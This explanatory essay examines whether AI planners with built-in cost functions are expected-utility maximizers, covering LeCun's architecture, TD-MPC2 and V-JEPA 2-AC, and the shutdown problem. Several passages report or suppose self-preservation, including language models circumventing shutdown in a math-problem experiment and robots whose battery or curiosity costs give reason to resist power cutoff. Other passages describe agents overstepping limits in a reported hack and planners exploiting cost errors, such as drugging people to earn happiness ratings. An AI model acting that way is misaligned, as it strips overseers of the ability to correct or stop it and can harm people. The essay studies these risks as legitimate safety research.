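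Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. This leaves the weaker claim that pressure against exploitation will push advanced systems closer to maximizing expected utility than they would otherwise be, mostly in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them. Yudkowsky's position is closer to this than critics sometimes allow. He accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but argues that if a powerful machine still goes in circles because the right answer is too hard to find, humans will not be able to see the circles either, and it may make sense for us to treat the machine as coherent. That is plausible for a machine far more capable than any human, but it gives little reason to expect coherence from a system whose mistakes people can still spot.

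In 2026 Levine restated the case for expecting maximizers in similarly modest terms. Because money pumps make agents with cyclic preferences poorer, competition may over time select for agents that we can model well as maximizing an objective, even if nobody designed them that way. Levine's second reason does not depend on money pumps. Engineers train most AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores actions with a numerical reward, so they write an objective down explicitly. He considers the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of treating agents as maximizers, since an agent would have to compare exponentially many possible futures. Real agents cannot do that, whether their objective comes from competition or from an engineer.

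## How does a system with a built-in cost choose its actions?

LeCun's 2022 proposal describes a complete machine that chooses its actions with a world model, a planner and a built-in cost. LeCun calls it a position paper, not a technical one, and credits almost all of its ideas to earlier work. Control engineers have used models to predict the effects of actions since the 1950s.

LeCun lists four ways to specify how a machine behaves. Designers can program each behavior for specific conditions, or write an objective and let the machine search for actions that achieve it. They can also train the machine to copy an expert, or have it infer the objective that the expert seems to pursue. LeCun prefers writing an objective to programming behaviors because it takes less work and copes better with surprises. For example, if boxes block the left turn at the pharmacy, a robot that minimizes delay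 can look for another way around, while one programmed to turn left there will run into them.

### The cost module

The cost module takes a state of the world, either the present one or one that the world model has predicted, and returns a single number. LeCun calls this number the energy and describes it as the agent's level of discomfort, so lower is better. It is the sum of two parts:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), \qquad IC(s) = \sum_{i} u_i\, IC_i(s), \qquad TC(s) = \sum_{j} v_j\, TC_j(s).$$

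$IC$ is the intrinsic cost, and $TC$ is the trainable cost, or critic. Each is a weighted sum of smaller costs. For a robot, the intrinsic terms might measure excessive force on its body, dangerous heat, high power consumption and a low battery. Designers could add terms that reward a legged robot for standing up. They could also reward any robot for seeking unfamiliar situations, which would give its world model more varied data to learn from.

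LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the machine's behavior can't drift in a bad direction as it learns. But only the individual terms $IC_i$ are fixed. A module called the configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ for the current task, which lets the agent focus on different subgoals at different times. Suppose one state scores 3 for delay and 1 for battery use, and another scores 1 for delay and 2 for battery use. With equal weights the totals are 4 and 3, so the second state is better. If the configurator triples the weight on battery use, the totals become 6 and 7, so the first state is better. We therefore need both the list of terms and the configurator's current weights to know what the machine is minimizing.

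The critic estimates later costs and also lets the configurator direct the agent toward a subgoal through a learned cost. In the simplest training scheme, the critic retrieves a past state $s_\tau$ from memory, along with the intrinsic cost recorded some time $\delta$ later, and learns to minimize $\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau)\rVert^2$. This critic predicts the cost at one later moment rather than the total of all future costs. LeCun mentions discounted totals as a more complex option.

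### The planning mode

The machine can act in two modes, which LeCun compares to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1 and System 2, the fast and slow kinds of human thought. The slow one, Mode-2, works like this:

1. The perception module turns signals from the sensors into a representation of the current state, $s[0]$.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, $a[0], \dots, a[T-1]$.
3. The world model predicts the state after each action in turn.
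4. The cost module scores every predicted state, and the machine adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, repeating steps 2 to 4 as often as necessary.
6. The actor carries out the first action, or the first few.
7. The machine stores the states and their costs in memory, where the critic can later learn from them, and starts again from step 1.

In symbols, the planner looks for the actions that solve

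$$\min_{a[0],\dots,a[T-1]} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t]), \qquad \text{where } s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t]).$$

Step 5 can be efficient because every module in the design is differentiable, so the machine can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total cost. If turning slightly more sharply in the second action would lower the total, the actor makes that change and calculates again. This works less well where the cost jumps suddenly, such as between just clearing a door frame and just hitting it. For these cases, LeCun suggests methods such as dynamic programming or tree search.

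These steps assume that the world model predicts exactly one next state for each action. LeCun describes this case for simplicity and says real situations differ, because the world involves chance, the machine sees only part of it, and the world model is imperfect. The sum above contains no probabilities, so designers still have to decide how to combine the costs of several possible futures.

Taken literally, the sum can also count the same cost more than once. Since $C$ includes the critic, the planner adds the critic's forecast at every step. If the critic forecasts all the cost still to come, a collision at step 5 counts once when it happens and again in each of the forecasts at steps 1 to 4. Anyone building the system would have to decide how to handle this, though a position paper can leave it open.

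### The reactive mode

In Mode-1 the machine doesn't plan. An amortized policy $A$ supplies the action directly:

$$a[0] = A(s[0]).$$

The machine makes this choice without using the world model or the cost. The cost module still runs, but only to score the current state and store the result in memory. The world model may also predict the next state, so that the machine can correct the model after observing what actually happens. Deleting the cost function from a robot in this mode would therefore not immediately change what the robot does.

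LeCun includes the reactive mode because planning takes a lot of computation. The design has one world model, which can work on only one task at a time, whereas several policies can run at once. The hospital robot could steer around chairs by reflex while its planner works out the route to the ward. The policy, which learns by imitating the planner's results, can also give the search a good starting point by supplying the first proposal in step 2, but the cost function still determines which plan is chosen.

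### Planning a few steps and estimating the rest

TD-MPC2 is a working algorithm with most of the same parts. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, tested it on 104 simulated control tasks, which included making four-legged and humanoid bodies walk and having robot arms pick up objects. It maximizes reward instead of minimizing cost. From the encoded current state $z_0$, the world model predicts the states $z_1, \dots, z_H$ that a plan would produce, and the plan's score is

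$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) \;+\; \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H).$$

$R$ is the predicted reward for one step, and $Q$ is the critic's estimate of the total discounted reward from step $H$ onward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The score includes the critic's estimate only once, at the end, so the planner doesn't count any reward twice. When outcomes are uncertain, the planner should maximize the expected value of this score.

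The planner searches much like the cross-entropy method, adjusting a probability distribution over actions after each round. To save time, it starts from its previous plan, shifted forward by one step, and takes some of its candidate action sequences from a learned policy. It then draws the action to execute at random from the final distribution, so two runs from the same state can differ slightly.

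Suppose the hospital robot is in the lobby with its parcel for the fourth floor. It plans three steps ahead with $\gamma = 0.9$. Each step costs 1 for delay, plus 1 or 2 for battery charge if the robot moves. TD-MPC2 would negate these costs and look for the largest total.

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Critic's estimate of later cost | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the lobby | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 11.46 |
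| Go to the elevators | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 9.79 |
| Take the service ramp | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 10.78 |

The total for the elevators, for instance, is

$$2 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 2 + 0.729 \times 6 \approx 9.79,$$

which is the lowest of the three, so the robot sets off for the elevators.

Without the critic's column, the totals would be 2.71 for waiting, 5.42 for the elevators and 7.13 for the ramp, so the robot would wait. One step later it would still be in the lobby with the same three totals, and it would wait again. It would choose the three-step plan with the lowest total every time and never deliver the parcel. Hansen and colleagues add the critic because a plan that is best over a short horizon is unlikely to be best for the whole task. The drawback is that the choice then depends heavily on an estimate. The critic accounts for 8.75 of the waiting plan's total of 11.46. If its estimate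 for the ramp were 3 instead of 5, the ramp's total would be 9.32 and the robot would take it.

### What the cost is in working systems

LeCun's examples of intrinsic costs, such as heat and battery charge, are quantities that an engineer could measure. The costs in systems that researchers have built are often harder to interpret. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which LeCun co-authored, describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a system that controls a robot arm. The researchers first trained an encoder, a network that turns images into long lists of numbers, on more than a million hours of internet video, according to a survey, *World Models* (2026). They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The training data had no labels for what task the arm was doing or whether it had succeeded.

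To set a task, someone gives the system a photograph of the desired result. The planner then minimizes

$$\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where $z_k$ encodes the current camera image, $s_k$ is the position of the arm, $z_g$ encodes the goal photograph, and $P$ is the predicted encoding after $T$ actions. The bars mean that the system subtracts one encoding from the other and adds up the absolute differences, over roughly 360,000 numbers. Engineers wrote this formula, but what the distance measures depends on what the encoder learned from videos. The formula has no term for force, battery charge or anything else on LeCun's list.

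This distance was a useful guide. In one reaching task, the correct move was 0.1 units along one axis, and the cost was lowest at a move of about 0.05 in the same direction. An arm that replans after every action can make up the difference with its next move. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm reached its target in every trial. It moved a cup to a new place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo, a model that the researchers had trained to imitate recorded movements. When the task was just to grasp the box, the arm succeeded in only 25% of trials.

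To move an object, however, the planner needed more than a photograph of the final goal, so the researchers added two others: one of the arm gripping the object and one of the object near its destination. The planner minimized the distance to the first of these for 4 steps, to the second for 10, and to the final goal for the last 4. The cost function therefore changed twice during a single task, on a schedule set by people. In LeCun's proposal, the configurator would choose subgoals like these.

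Cost functions that look only at the end of a plan have another weakness. LeWorldModel, or LeWM, a 2026 system that LeCun also co-authored, scores a plan by the squared distance between its predicted final state and the goal. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Traj-LeWM*, observe that two plans with the same predicted endpoint get the same score no matter how they get there. If the predictions were perfect, this might not matter for a task that is only about reaching the goal. But predictions are often wrong, and the path can contain evidence about whether a plan will really work. Their system, Traj-LeWM, therefore adds a learned cost for the whole trajectory:

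$$\lVert \hat z_{H} - z_g \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\, \tilde S(\hat z_0, \dots, \hat z_H \mid g).$$

$\tilde S$ is the rescaled output of a network with about 825,000 parameters. The network assigns each step a cost based on the current state, the change to the next state, the remaining difference from the goal and how far along the plan is, then averages the costs over the steps. It learns what makes a path good only from pairs of trajectories in which an expert's trajectory should get a lower cost than a worse one. The worse one may be the expert's trajectory paired with the wrong goal, the same trajectory with noise added in the middle, or a failed attempt by the system's own planner.

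Huang and colleagues tested the system on four simulated tasks: pushing a block, manipulating a cube, moving a jointed arm to a target, and getting from one room to another. The figures are success rates in percent.

| System and cost used for planning | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | Two-Room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, endpoint only | 96 | 74 | 86 | 87 | 85.8 |
| Traj-LeWM, endpoint only | 98 | 80 | 84 | 94 | 89.0 |
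| Traj-LeWM, trajectory only | 78 | 69 | 94 | 80 | 80.3 |
| Traj-LeWM, both | 99 | 88 | 93 | 94 | 93.5 |

The second row shows that training with the trajectory cost helps even when the planner doesn't use that cost, because the training also improves the encoder. On a physical robot arm, successes rose from 10 to 14 out of 20 and collisions fell from 4 to 2. The researchers call this preliminary evidence, which seems right given that there were only 20 short tasks.

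The weight on the trajectory cost is partly a matter of tuning. Huang and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.8, with a different value for most of the tasks. The system also rescales the trajectory cost so that it varies about as much as the endpoint distance does across a set of sample plans. A different set of samples would give a somewhat different scale, which could reverse the ranking of two closely matched plans.

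TD-MPC2 also learns its objective. During training, each task's simulator computes rewards using a function its designers wrote, and a network learns to predict those rewards. When the system plans, it maximizes the network's predictions, not the simulator's function. The predictions may closely match the simulator's rewards in familiar situations but differ from them in unfamiliar ones. Hansen and colleagues add that the rewards could come from human preferences, success labels, or the distance to a goal in a learned representation.

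This complicates the idea that a written cost function shows what a system is trying to do. An observer can still compute a learned cost for two plans and check whether the planner picked the one with the lower cost, which is enough to catch many inconsistent choices. But the observer can't tell which plans the cost favors in general by reading 825,000 parameters. The engineers of these systems decided where the cost enters the procedure, but much of what it rewards was determined by training.

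### Where these systems stand in late 2026

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says TD-MPC2 remains one of the strongest planning agents for continuous control, but counts reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks among the open problems. In the original experiments, Hansen and colleagues trained single agents of different sizes on 80 tasks at once. The average score rose from 16.0 out of 100 with 1 million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million.

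Planning quickly and far ahead is harder for robots that work from camera images. In a timed comparison in *V-JEPA 2*, V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action, although it planned only one action ahead. Cosmos, a world model that generates video, took 4 minutes per action, even though it considered a tenth as many candidates per round. Longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate from step to step and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. V-JEPA 2-AC was also sensitive to camera position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked throughout the experiments.

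LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) to develop this approach. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs says it aims to build world models that let a system predict the consequences of its actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails". LeCun has made a stronger claim, quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, that such systems can "by construction" do nothing except accomplish the goals people give them.

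The company has said little about products. It has a partnership with the healthcare company Nabla, but in September Michael Rabbat, its vice president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Begeek's *World models* (2026) adds that even the partners and suppliers of companies in this field sometimes don't know exactly what those companies are working on.

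The research is easier to follow, because AMI Labs promises open publications and LeCun has continued to co-author papers on planning. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from his circle in late May strengthened the theory behind predicting encodings instead of pixels, but also showed that current models are still brittle. Besides LeWM, his 2026 papers include a study by Terver and colleagues of how the choice of encoder, predictor and planner affects performance on physical tasks. In another, Destrade and colleagues train the encoder so that the distance between a state and a goal approximates a value function, as Huang and colleagues explain. The planner still minimizes a simple distance, but the encoder now handles much of the critic's job of estimating future costs.

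## Which parts of the dispute does a built-in objective settle?

A planner that scores every plan with a single number already has some of the properties that the coherence argument tries to derive from the threat of losses. We can check whether it ranks its options consistently by looking at how it computes the score. This argument by construction removes several of the critics' objections for the choice a planner makes at one moment.

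### The argument by construction

Let $J(p)$ be the total cost that the planner predicts for plan $p$, and suppose it prefers $p$ to $q$ whenever $J(p) < J(q)$. These preferences are complete and transitive because numbers have a definite order. Adding another plan to the list can't reverse the order of two plans already on it, as long as the designers don't rescale the costs to fit the list.

Such a planner has no preferential gaps either. If the hospital robot found a second set of elevators with the same total as the first, 9.79, it would be indifferent between the two, and taking 0.01 off either total would make it prefer that set. The money pump for completeness works only against an agent that still has no preference after such an improvement.

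All of this depends on the objective being a single number. Suppose the designers had scored delay and battery use separately and told the planner to prefer a plan only if it was better on one and no worse on the other. The planner would then have no preference between a plan with 3 minutes of delay that uses 6 units of charge and a plan with 5 minutes that uses 4. It would still have no preference if the first plan's delay were cut to 2.9 minutes, so it would have a preferential gap even though engineers had written down every part of its objective. LeCun's weighted sum removes the gap by fixing how many minutes of delay a unit of charge is worth. With equal weights, both plans total 9, and cutting the first plan's delay to 2.9 minutes lowers its total to 8.9, which makes it the better plan.

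Completeness and transitivity are only two of the four axioms. Whether the planner also satisfies independence and continuity depends on how it combines the costs of several possible futures.

The argument also answers Shah's objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Shah starts with the behavior and finds a function to fit it, whereas a planner's designers choose the function first. A robot that can take any of four actions at each of 25 steps has about $10^{15}$ possible sequences, and only a few of them minimize a typical cost function. The claim that the planner minimized its cost can therefore be false, and anyone who knows the function and the predictions can check it.

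The designers also decide whether the utility function covers momentary states or whole histories. Some goals require histories. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to show whether that goal was met, because records from earlier years may be missing or false.

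LeCun's planner adds up the costs of individual states, so it can count the years in which nobody reads the book. This sum can't express a preference for an unbroken run of years with readers, where a second missed year makes nothing worse, unless the description of each state includes a record of earlier misses. The designers' choice of this form of cost answers a question that the theorems left open, but it also excludes some goals that people have.

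The argument from a built-in objective doesn't need the representation theorem to derive a utility function from preferences, because the engineers specify the function themselves. Thornley's objection that the theorems don't connect expected utility with dominated strategies doesn't affect the argument either, because the planner would rank plans by cost even if no trader could exploit a machine that ranked them another way.

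### Behaving like a maximizer and being built as one

In a comment on Grace's essay, Ngo distinguished two meanings of calling a system an expected-utility maximizer. The first is only that some utility function fits its behavior, which Shah had shown to be true of everything. The second is that something inside the system represents its goals and produces its choices. Grace's reply to Shah depended on the second meaning, but Ngo thought nobody had yet explained what those internal features would be in a real agent.

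Ngo compared utility to health points in a computer game. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and somebody could prove theorems about them, such as that having more is always better. People also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Another commenter replied that a theory of health points would still be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted that it might help with that, but thought it would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver.

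A planner with a built-in cost resembles the game character more than the patient. The program computes an actual number before each choice, and if an engineer doubles the weight on battery use, the robot may take a different route. The design supplies the mechanism missing from the theorems. It also fits a definition proposed in 2019 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which an optimizer is a system that searches internally through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Ngo found "explicitly represented" hard to apply to human brains, but it is much easier to apply to a cost module.

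Without such a module, researchers have to look for goals in behavior, which is harder. Some definitions of goal-directedness require a "goal-slot" inside the system, but Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose one that uses only the policy. They ask how much more likely a policy is to result from optimizing a randomly drawn reward function than from drawing a policy at random. In small simulated worlds with ten states and four actions, they trained a classifier to distinguish optimized policies from random ones. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which optimized policies did less often. A measure like this can suggest that a system is pursuing a goal, but it doesn't identify the goal.

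A utility function that merely fits past behavior may also fail to fit the next choice, whereas engineers can keep a built-in cost module fixed and inspect it again later.

Ngo has also given a reason not to trust the diagram too much. He predicted that a very capable system trained without a separate world model would still plan using an implicit one. He also predicted that if a system did have a separate world model, that model would be so abstract that the system's architecture would reveal little about its thinking. Some commenters on LeCun's proposal worry that the critic or the world model might learn to do its own planning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on designs like LeCun's, considers this unlikely because designers can tailor each component's training to its job. Nobody has built a system of this kind that is capable enough to test these predictions. In today's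 robots, engineers can usually tell which component chose the action.

### Which choices and systems it covers

Coherence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense is a property of preferences at a single moment, as Ngo stresses in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. No theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, and people sometimes have good reasons to change theirs. The argument by construction likewise shows that the robot's rankings of plans at 2:00 and at 2:01 are each consistent, but not that they agree with each other.

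Not every decision goes through the planner. The robot may steer around a chair using a reactive policy that doesn't evaluate the cost function. Something must also determine how long the planner searches, and LeCun leaves open how the configurator should choose the weights in the cost function. The planner's choices might therefore satisfy the axioms while the robot's behavior as a whole violates them.

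Most AI agents in use today are built on language models, which have no written cost function that they minimize when they act. The argument by construction therefore gives no reason to expect these agents to become planners. Grace lists explicit design as one way that pressure toward coherence might work. LeCun's proposal shows how engineers could build an objective into a system, but it doesn't establish how many engineers will do so.

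A system without a built-in objective also won't necessarily do as it is told. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown and continued in 88% to 95% of trials. A request to allow the shutdown reduced the figure to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so much of it seems to have come from unclear instructions. Whatever the cause, the models behaved this way without a written utility function.

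### Will developers choose to build such systems?

Shah considered this question in 2019, separately from the theorems. Shah notes that people who want machines to help achieve their goals need only the person and the machine *together* to pursue a goal, even though it seems natural to build machines with goals. For example, a person might decide each morning what an agent should do, and the agent might plan only until the evening. The agent would then have no long-term goal of its own, though Shah doesn't claim that this would be safe, since a powerful system could do a lot of damage in a day.

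Shah finds another reason more persuasive. A machine that searches for ways to reach a goal can find ones that people haven't thought of. The standard example is the 37th move in a game of Go that the program AlphaGo won against a human champion. A machine that only imitates people would be unlikely to find such moves. Because of the risks, Shah still recommends looking for alternatives, such as a system that learns how people reason and then reasons for longer than they could, or one that stays uncertain about its goal and asks when the uncertainty matters.

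At the time, Shah guessed that reinforcement learning was the method most likely to produce systems that outperform humans. Its mathematics describes an agent that maximizes future reward, but the agents researchers had trained mostly repeated what had worked before. Shah therefore thought the success of reinforcement learning was weaker evidence for goal-directed AI than the mathematics suggested.

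One commenter added that groups that don't trust each other might agree to share a machine if they could all verify that its written objective combined their interests. It would be harder for them to verify the intentions of a distant person who controlled a machine without goals.

These are plausible incentives, and LeCun's company has already attracted investors. But the most capable systems of 2026 came from other methods. The representation theorem doesn't help predict whether developers will choose built-in objectives, because that depends on engineering and business.

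### Designers can also build in gaps

Engineers who can give a machine a complete ranking can also give it an incomplete one. Thornley has proposed using incomplete rankings to solve the shutdown problem, which is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

Thorstad explains a theorem about this problem that Thornley published in 2024. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. It can interfere to reduce the chance to 10%, or try to get the button pressed and raise the chance to 90%. If it values continuing at 10 and shutting down at 2, its options are worth

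$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{leave the button alone:} \quad & 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6, \\
\text{prevent pressing:} \quad & 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.2, \\
\text{cause pressing:} \quad & 0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8.
\end{aligned}
$$

An agent that prefers not to be shut down prevents people from pressing its shutdown button. If it preferred to be shut down, it would try to get them to press it. Thornley proves this for any agent that meets six conditions, including that it plans by reasoning backward from later choices and that it cares about interfering with the button only because of the effects.

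An agent with complete preferences can avoid both kinds of interference if it is exactly indifferent between continuing and shutting down, but any small improvement to either option ends the indifference. A planner that scores every plan with a single number has this problem. Its complete preferences are a success by the standard of the argument by construction, but Thornley sees them as a reason to consider a different design.

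Thornley's alternative is an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. A robot of this kind would prefer delivering ten parcels in a two-hour shift to delivering nine in two hours, but would have no preference between a two-hour shift and a one-hour shift. Adding a parcel to the longer shift wouldn't create a preference, so this is a preferential gap and not indifference. Designers could build it into a planner by having it compare plans only with others of the same length and then choose a length at random. The program would still contain a cost function, but no utility function would fit its preferences. If $S$ is the short shift, $L$ the long one and $L^+$ the long one with an extra parcel, treating the lack of preference as indifference would require

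$$u(S) = u(L) \quad \text{and} \quad u(S) = u(L^+), \quad \text{although} \quad u(L^+) > u(L).$$

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave roughly like this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game. They measured two things. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l \Pr(l)\,\log_2 \Pr(l).$$

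Usefulness measures how close the agent comes to the most coins it could be expected to collect in a game of a given length, averaged over the game lengths it brings about. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. Suppose the hospital robot could deliver one parcel in a short shift or ten in a long one. A robot that always chose the long shift would deliver ten and score 0 for neutrality. One that chose each length half the time would score 1 for neutrality and deliver 5.5 on average. Both would get a perfect score for usefulness, because each delivers as many parcels as possible in the shift it chooses. The loss has no upper limit, since the long shift could include any number of parcels.

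Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not I go to jail, I will be richer if I don't pay, so I shouldn't pay. Someone who reasons this way ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores that pressing the button gives it more time.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Some loss of usefulness is intended, because Thornley wants to avoid agents that will do a lot to keep running. But ordinary work also involves keeping a machine running. If recharging its battery counts as extending a run, a neutral robot might not recharge. The proposal therefore depends on designers separating the extensions they want from the ones they don't.

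Thorstad also doubts that the theorem shows shutdown to be as hard as it seems, because the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. A request could lead an agent to believe that continuing may be disastrous, and an agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it had obeyed. In a planner, engineers have to build in either response. The world model must predict the harm that prompted the request, or the cost function must penalize ignoring the request. A robot whose cost function covers only delay, charge and collisions might learn from the request only that somebody is about to interrupt its delivery.

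*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further than Thornley by treating incomplete preferences as a requirement for safety, not just one possible design. It represents each act as a shutdown instruction paired with a task, and requires that preferences about tasks and preferences about shutdown be independent of each other.

Thornley also co-wrote *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for testing language models directly by inserting a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work. The agent can check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. The researchers also analyze the reasons agents give for refusing, such as wanting to put the task first.

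### Which utility function?

Thornley and others debated whether advanced AI systems will be maximizers. The question mattered because people expected maximizers to be dangerous. If a planner already has a utility function, we need to know what that function rewards.

LeCun argues that the system can be made safe because people write its objective and can therefore steer it. Designers can add guardrail terms to the intrinsic cost, so that any plan that breaks a safety rule gets a high cost. He also suggests social drives, such as seeking human company, enjoying praise and finding people's pain unpleasant. He denies that intelligence by itself creates a desire to dominate, and expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, through repeated testing and improvement.

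In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports that LeCun has "zero concerns" about recent incidents involving rogue AI agents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. His critics could accept that description and still find it alarming, because if an agent can cause a serious incident while doing exactly what people asked, building a machine that faithfully pursues its objective doesn't make it safe.

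Byrnes makes the most detailed case against LeCun's proposal. He argues that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost, and that some of LeCun's own examples would work against human control. A robot penalized for a low battery has a reason to stop people from cutting off its power, and one rewarded for curiosity has a reason to resist anyone who keeps it away from new situations. Removing those terms wouldn't be enough, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell can create the same incentives.

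The social drives might counteract this, but LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes considers how engineers might implement them. They could pay people to watch video from the robot's camera and rate how happy the humans in it seem, train a network to predict the ratings, freeze the network and put it in the cost module. This network might give an excellent score to a scene in which the robot has strapped people to beds and given them so much heroin that they keep thanking it. Byrnes doesn't predict that the robot would do this, but he argues that nothing in the proposal gives us a strong reason to think it wouldn't do this or something equally bad.

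One reply is that trained networks often handle new situations sensibly. Thorstad makes this argument against a different theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad says that in practice, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake.

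This is reassuring about most new situations, but less so when a planner searches for the lowest score. Suppose the network wrongly gives one plan in a thousand an extremely low score. A planner that examines 9,000 plans will find about nine of these and choose one of them over every plan the network scored correctly. Byrnes notes that the planner can also exploit mistakes in the critic. Better data would make such mistakes rarer, but a planner that searches more widely would find more of those that remain.

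A commenter raised a further difficulty. The cost module receives encodings from the perception module and the world model, not raw video, so a frozen cost function may start to measure something else if those encodings change as the system learns. Designers can freeze the encoder too, as they did in V-JEPA 2-AC, but then the system can't improve how it represents what it sees.

Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, though nobody knows what those lines are. He also sees an advantage in having separate components, because researchers know which part estimates value and how it learns. But he thinks the question is too important to get only a few sentences, even in an early position paper. This seems right, because LeCun's design includes a place for a safe objective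 without explaining how to write one.

Ivan Vendrov, another writer on AI safety, asked what would follow if the first transformative AI had LeCun's design. He expected it to be easier to interpret than a system without explicit planning, because we could explain an action by pointing to the low-cost state that the planner predicted. But most of its intelligence would go into prediction, and its motives would come from fairly simple drives. Vendrov thought people would be unable to tell in advance whether it would behave safely, so much would depend on what precautions its deployers took. Safety work would resemble that on self-driving cars, where engineers understand the parts but need extensive testing to learn how they interact. Byrnes considered this too pessimistic, because designers choose the drives and the training environment.

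Commenters on Vendrov's analysis returned to the coherence debate. One thought the design was clearly a utility maximizer and therefore dangerous by default. Another agreed that the design was dangerous but doubted that it was a utility maximizer, because the configurator can change the cost function over time and so leave the agent open to exploitation. The first replied that the agent still bases each decision on an explicit calculation of expected value, which may be enough to make it seek power, according to work by the AI researcher Alexander Turner.

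Both commenters have a point. The system can minimize a cost at every step even if that cost changes from one step to the next. But the appeal to Turner's work is weaker than it looks. Turner and colleagues proved that in certain environments, the best policies for most reward functions keep more options open. For example, if a robot can end up in any of four states, including being switched off, and we assign the rewards at random, being switched off will be the best outcome only a quarter of the time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that facts about most variants of an agent's value function reveal little about how that agent will behave.

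This objection is especially strong when engineers have written the function down. If the hospital robot's function subtracts 5 for losing power and 1 for blocking the door to the room with its power switch, the robot has a reason to block the door, but not if the function subtracts 20 for blocking it. We can tell by comparing the two numbers, provided that the robot predicts the consequences correctly and the engineers included a penalty for blocking the door.

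## Is minimizing a built-in cost the same as maximizing expected utility?

A planner that scores every plan with a single number has complete and transitive preferences. If nothing is uncertain, that is enough to describe it as maximizing utility, because a utility function can express any such preferences among outcomes, as Hibbard (2015) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. But a robot's plan can turn out in several ways. The cost function gives each possible outcome a number, and the planner still needs a rule for turning those numbers into a score for the plan.

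Suppose the hospital robot can take the main corridor, which always takes 10 minutes, or a shortcut through the kitchens. The shortcut takes 5 minutes nine times in ten, but one time in ten the far door is locked and it takes 40. The cost is the number of minutes.

| How the planner combines the costs | Corridor | Shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 8.5 | Shortcut |
| Most likely case only | 10 | 5 | Shortcut |
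| Worst case | 10 | 40 | Corridor |
| Average of the worst fifth of cases | 10 | 22.5 | Corridor |
| Average plus 0.1 times the variance | 10 | 19.5 | Corridor |
| Average of the squared cost | 100 | 182.5 | Corridor |

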